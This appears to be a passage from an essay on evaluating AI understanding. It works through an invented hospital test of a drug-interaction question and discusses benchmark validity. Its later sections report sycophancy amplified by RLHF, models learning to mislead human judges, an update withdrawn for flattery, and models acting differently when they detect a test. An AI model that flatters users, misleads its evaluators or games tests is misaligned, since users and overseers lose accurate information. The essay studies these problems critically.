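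Testing for caring would require a different experiment, in which the answer that pleases Leila is not the one that helps her. She might ask the model to agree that she should give up her career after one failed exam. Researchers could then check whether representations of her longer-term interests influenced the answer, or only representations of what she wanted to hear. A model might write her the same gentle reply in either case. She would feel equally understood, and she could not tell from the reply whether her interests had influenced it.

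## What each account asks of an evaluation

Leila cannot tell from a chatbot's reply whether her interests influenced it, and a hospital may have similar trouble telling whether a model understands the advice it gives about medicines. Suppose the hospital will let a model answer nurses' questions without a pharmacist's check only if the model understands why two particular drugs must not be combined. The hospital needs a test of that understanding, and the rival accounts of understanding imply different standards for passing it.

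The drugs are clarithromycin, an antibiotic, and simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol. An enzyme called CYP3A4 breaks simvastatin down. Clarithromycin blocks this enzyme, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can seriously damage the patient's muscles. The blocked enzyme is the intermediate concept because it links taking both drugs to the muscle damage.

### Three studies that disagree

The hospital commissions three studies of one model. All the numbers in them are invented.

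In the panel study, 20 clinicians each hold two 30-minute typed conversations, one with the model and one with a pharmacist, without knowing which is which. Researchers limit the length of replies because people tend to favour long ones. After each conversation, the clinician says whether the respondent understands why the drugs must not be combined.

The case study uses 120 cases. In 60, researchers change one detail of a well-known drug pair so that the correct answer changes. They might replace clarithromycin with azithromycin, a related antibiotic that hardly affects the enzyme, or with rifampicin, which makes the body produce more of it. The other 60 cases describe invented drugs and give laboratory results from which the answer follows. In every case, the model must predict whether the first drug makes the second build up, makes the body clear it too quickly, or does neither.

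Linguists use altered cases in a similar way. Millière and Buckner describe a test in which a model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" or "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly choose "is". In the drug cases, the familiar warning is the misleading cue, like the nearest noun here. Goldstein and Stanovsky point out that a model relying on an accidental pattern must fail wherever the pattern breaks.

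For the causal intervention, researchers find the internal representation that becomes active when the model processes text about a drug that blocks the enzyme. They replace it with the representation for a drug that increases the enzyme. If the model uses this concept, its answer should change from simvastatin building up to the body clearing it too quickly.

| Study (invented numbers) | Result | Comparison |
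|---|---|---|
| Panel | 18 of 20 clinicians say the model understands | 16 of 20 say so of the pharmacist |
| Altered cases | 38 of 60 correct | the model gets 58 of 60 unaltered pairs right |
| Invented drugs | 28 of 60 correct | guessing would give 20; pharmacists average 54 |
| Intervention, familiar drugs | 41 of 50 answers switch as predicted | 2 of 50 switch after a random change of equal size |
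| Intervention, invented drugs | 6 of 40 answers switch as predicted | 1 of 40 switches after a random change |

The panel judges that the model understands, the cases suggest that it doesn't, and the intervention suggests that it uses the right concept only for familiar drugs. These results have different implications under each account.

| Account | What the test measures | What counts as an error | Who may overrule whom | What researchers must report |
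|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency model | the right judges' response | a verdict reached in poor conditions | better-placed judges overrule worse-placed ones | who judged, what they knew, how long they probed, how far they agreed |
| Reference-fixing model | whether the system shares the hidden nature of the clear cases | a verdict that conflicts with that nature | findings about mechanism overrule judges | the same details, the samples, and which findings would change the verdict |
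| Objective interpretationism | how well "it understands" predicts the answers | a failed prediction | a better hypothesis overrules a worse one | the rival hypotheses and their success on fresh cases |
| Functionalism | abilities and the states behind them | a pass without the ability, or a failure despite it | broader tests overrule narrower ones and judges | the required abilities, choice of cases, pass mark and human scores |
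| Mechanistic account | whether the required process produces the answers | a right answer from the wrong process | interventions overrule answers and judges | how researchers found the representation, their controls and their failures |

### Running a panel

On the transparency model, the hospital's language model understands, provided that the clinicians are the right judges and half an hour of typed conversation is a favourable condition. Its mistakes on the altered cases cannot show otherwise. The researchers could show the clinicians those mistakes and ask them again, but the clinicians' new verdict, not the mistakes, would then settle the matter.

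Because the result depends on the clinicians, the hospital should describe them fully. They are experts on drugs, but readers also need to know how much they know about language models, whether they knew that some respondents were machines, and whether they would gain from a positive result. The hospital should also publish the exact question, because clinicians may answer "Does this respondent understand why the drugs must not be combined?" differently from "Would you trust this respondent?"

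The hospital can express the clinicians' agreement as a number. If we pick two of the 20 at random, the chance that they gave the same verdict on the model is 81 per cent. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so researchers often correct for chance:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Here kappa is (0.81 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But each clinician held a different conversation, so some of their disagreement may come from the questions they asked. The hospital could measure how much by having other clinicians read the same transcripts. The panel of twenty is also small, so the share saying yes in a much larger group of similar clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

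*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports most of these details for its judges. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check a model's answer about a long story, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program. The study paid judges more for correct verdicts. A hospital that accepted the transparency model could not reward correct verdicts in this way, because its only answer key would be the judges' verdicts. It could pay clinicians for agreeing with one another, but this would encourage them to guess the popular answer.

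A reference-fixing evaluation also starts with a panel, but the clinicians only pick out samples. They might question 30 people and several models, and name the ones that clearly understand the interaction. Researchers would then look for a mechanism that those samples share and check whether the hospital's model has it. If the model lacked it, the 18 clinicians who said yes would be wrong. The clinicians still have some authority as a group, because if most of the clear cases lacked the proposed mechanism, researchers should conclude that they had found the wrong one.

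Nobody can complete this procedure while the mechanism of human understanding is unknown, but the hospital can report the panel's verdict as provisional and say in advance what would change it. It might commit to withdrawing the verdict for any class of drugs on which the intervention changes fewer than half the answers. With the invented results, the verdict would then stand only for familiar drugs. Without such a commitment, researchers who liked the verdict could dismiss any finding about the mechanism that counted against it as irrelevant.

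### Reading the cases and the intervention

A functionalist would say that the clinicians were mistaken, probably because they asked mostly about well-known drugs. But the case study tests understanding only if its cases require the right abilities. A critic could object that a pharmacist can know why clarithromycin and simvastatin interact but be unable to interpret laboratory results for an invented drug. The pharmacists' score of 90 per cent on these cases partly answers this objection, since it suggests that people who understand the familiar interaction can usually handle the unfamiliar ones.

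An objective interpretationist would compare hypotheses about the model. If it merely recited textbook warnings, it would get every altered case wrong, because it would give the answer for the original pair. If it understood the subject as well as pharmacists do, it should get about 90 per cent right. It got 63 per cent, so neither hypothesis fits. If the hospital also found that the model gave the answer for the original pair in 18 of its 22 mistakes on altered cases, a better hypothesis would be that the model usually reasons about the enzyme when it knows the drugs, but a famous warning sometimes overrides this reasoning.

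The intervention supports the same hypothesis. Changing the representation of a blocked enzyme changed most answers about familiar drugs but few about invented ones. A mechanistic theorist can conclude that the model contains part of the process that understanding requires but seldom uses it for unfamiliar drugs. The second half of this conclusion is less secure, because the model may represent invented enzymes somewhere the researchers did not look. They should search for another representation before saying that the model has none.

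### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. To have high construct validity, the hospital's cases should cover all the ways drugs interact, including those that don't involve enzymes, and high scores should predict fewer mistakes on the wards. Scores should also correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same understanding than with scores on tests of something else, such as grammar.

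On the transparency model, understanding consists in the response of the right judges in the right conditions, so a panel of those judges in those conditions has perfect construct validity by definition. On the other accounts, any test could fail to measure understanding, and designers of AI tests seldom show that theirs succeed.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and used a small language model to reduce these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose the 445 and examined how each article defined its subject, selected its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

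About 78 per cent of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. About 12 per cent took all their tasks from easily obtained data, and another 27 per cent took some of them from such data. Fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers were not perfectly consistent either. When two of them coded the same article, their average kappa was 0.52, lower than that of the imaginary clinicians.

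One of their examples shows how a convenient source can mislead. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it may not predict its performance with large numbers. Textbook drug pairs have a similar drawback, because the model was trained on textbooks that contain the answers. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a paper on translated benchmarks, reports a more direct warning for the hospital, a 2025 finding that high scores on medical exam questions did not predict performance on real clinical records.

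Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define the quality precisely, test its parts separately, keep some questions secret and analyse the model's mistakes. They say that for many qualities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. A mechanistic theorist would agree, though Bean and colleagues do not endorse an account of understanding. According to *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argues that accuracy on a benchmark seldom establishes that a model has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

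Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested construct validity with new data. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight that gave unreliable or uninformative rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The way a benchmark was scored predicted its similarity to others better than the ability it was supposed to measure did.

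Some benchmarks may measure the wrong thing. In one question from a popular test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that this test ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like other tests of bias did. They caution that some models may be better at nearly everything, which would make benchmarks for different abilities rank models similarly.

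*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) addresses part of this problem. Larger language models tend to score higher on most tests, so an "ability" that statisticians extract from the scores may be little more than a measure of size. Kearns's statistical model separates ability from size by letting size influence abilities, and abilities influence scores with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than earlier methods based on size did.

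The hospital should therefore check whether the format of its studies explains part of the disagreement between them. The clinicians heard free conversation, while the case study offered three possible answers. Researchers could ask the model about invented drugs in conversation and turn the clinicians' favourite questions into three-way choices. If the model did well on familiar drugs and badly on invented ones in both formats, format would not explain the disagreement.

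*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a way to proceed without settling what understanding is. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to other abilities and to test results. For the hospital, this theory might predict that a model that understands the interaction can also advise on a safer antibiotic, notice when a warning does not apply, and explain the risk to a patient. Functionalists will recognize this as a description of a role. But the proposal does not claim that the ability really exists inside the model, so an interpretivist could use it too.

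### Training a model to win approval

Training on people's rankings of replies is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings, and developers adjust the language model so that its replies get higher predicted scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when this makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the idealized case, training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

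*new probability is proportional to old probability × e^(β × reward),*

where β measures how strongly the training pursues reward. Suppose a nurse writes that clarithromycin and simvastatin are surely safe together, and that before training the model agrees with her 20 per cent of the time and corrects her 80 per cent of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and β is 2, the model will agree 65 per cent of the time after training. If the rewards are the other way round, it will agree only 3 per cent of the time. Training that follows approval can therefore help or harm, depending on what the raters approve of. Shapira and colleagues also show that a model that was already almost certain to correct her would change very little. In their experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common.

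Developers have seen such effects in released products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering to be reliable. It also cites a study in which some models complied with illogical medical requests every time.

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on approval makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one experiment, training raised the share of answers that readers accepted by 9.4 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct overall. Readers accepted 47 per cent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained and 70 per cent afterwards.

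These figures are weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the stories so short that the model usually could not work out the answer. The reward model had not seen the stories. When they repeated the experiment with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the part with human readers. They also accept that training on people's feedback can create an incentive to mislead those people.

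Suppose the hospital's developer trains the language model on clinicians' approval. A new panel then votes 20 to 0 that it understands, but its scores on altered cases and invented drugs stay the same. A functionalist would say the language model has become better at seeming to understand. On the transparency model, if the new panel is well placed, the language model is at least as good a case of understanding as before, and the training has not failed.

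A paint company could make red paint by mixing pigments, asking people with normal sight whether the result looks red in daylight, and adjusting the mixture until everyone says yes. If understanding worked the same way, training a model on the approval of the right judges would be an excellent way to produce it. But if a model were trained on clinicians' approval of its answers about drugs, most people would want to know whether it had learned about drugs or about what clinicians approve of.

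A defender of the transparency model can reply that the training spoils the favourable conditions, as if the paint company had tinted its customers' glasses instead of improving its paint. A model that flatters clinicians, or writes so confidently that they stop checking, affects their judgement in a way that has nothing to do with enzymes, so their approval no longer counts.

The reply works for influences that we can describe without mentioning understanding. The hospital can exclude flattery and even false statements about drugs, because whether such statements are true does not depend on whether the model understands them. But the training might also teach the model to predict which follow-up questions clinicians ask and to prepare excellent answers to those questions alone. Each answer would be true, relevant and polite. To exclude this influence, the defender has to require the judges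 to ask questions the training did not prepare the model for, and the natural reason is that only those questions show whether the model understands.

The defender also cannot exclude all training on approval. Pupils learn what pleases their examiners, and we still accept examiners' judgments of them. But the transparency model specifies the response without saying how a system should produce it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) finds a similar gap in training models to persuade. If the reward depends on changing people's beliefs and nothing specifies how, models learn to earn it in unintended ways.

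### Explaining a paper on video

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has responded to AI with a new test of human understanding. Authors who submit papers to its 2027 meeting must explain them on video. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organizers worry that people who write papers this way could not answer basic questions at the conference.

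STOC's *Author Video Instructions* ask for a 20- to 30-minute recording in which at least one author is visible and explains the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

This gives reviewers authority over which papers to accept, but they can still be wrong about who understands. An author may understand a proof but explain it badly, or may memorize a good script without understanding the proof. With a recording, reviewers also cannot interrupt to ask a new question, as an examiner could. STOC's *Call for Papers* describes the policy as an experiment, and the evaluation is still based mainly on the paper itself.

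The test is still reasonable for people, because someone who can speak clearly for half an hour about why a proof works usually understands it. It would be a poor test for a language model, because models learn from enormous numbers of explanations, and the Potemkin study found that they could define concepts correctly and then misuse them. The hospital's clinicians should therefore spend little of their half hour asking why the two drugs clash and most of it changing the drugs in the question.

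### When the choice of account changes the decision

Much of the hospital's work would be the same under any of the accounts. It should decide what to test before seeing the results, test the same version of the model it plans to use, keep its questions out of the training data and give pharmacists the same tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that researchers should state in advance what decision a score will support. The hospital should also mix test questions with ordinary ones, since a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Even a defender of the transparency model has reason to give the panel novel cases, because judges who have never seen the language model struggle are not well placed to judge whether it understands.

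The accounts disagree about what the hospital should do under its rule that a model must have understanding before it may answer unchecked. On the transparency model, the panel's verdict is enough for the hospital to go ahead. A functionalist would refuse, because the model fails too many cases that pharmacists get right. A mechanistic theorist could support a limited trial with familiar drugs, if engineers can check during each conversation whether the model is using the representation of the blocked enzyme. On the reference-fixing model, the hospital would rely on a verdict that later research might overturn, so it would have to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

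The hospital could also drop the word "understands" from its rule. Friedman and Duede argue that people can often tell from a model's behaviour when to use and trust it, without deciding whether it has mental states. Suppose nurses ask 1,000 questions a week, 950 about textbook pairs and 50 about drugs too new for the textbooks. If the model's error rates match those in the case study, it will make about 32 mistakes on the textbook questions and about 27 on the others. A pharmacist who checked only the 50 questions about new drugs could catch nearly half of the mistakes.

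This calculation does not depend on an account of understanding, but it assumes that questions from the wards will resemble those in the study. The assumption matters most when functionalists and mechanistic theorists disagree. Imagine another model that gets 95 per cent of the altered and novel cases right, although no intervention on the blocked enzyme changes its answers. A functionalist would probably approve it, but a mechanistic theorist would worry that it relies on a shortcut that the cases did not expose. The hospital can reduce that worry by testing more varied cases, but it cannot test an interaction that nobody has discovered. If it expects many new drugs and a mistake could kill a patient, it has good reason to keep the pharmacist's check until researchers can explain how the model gets its answers.
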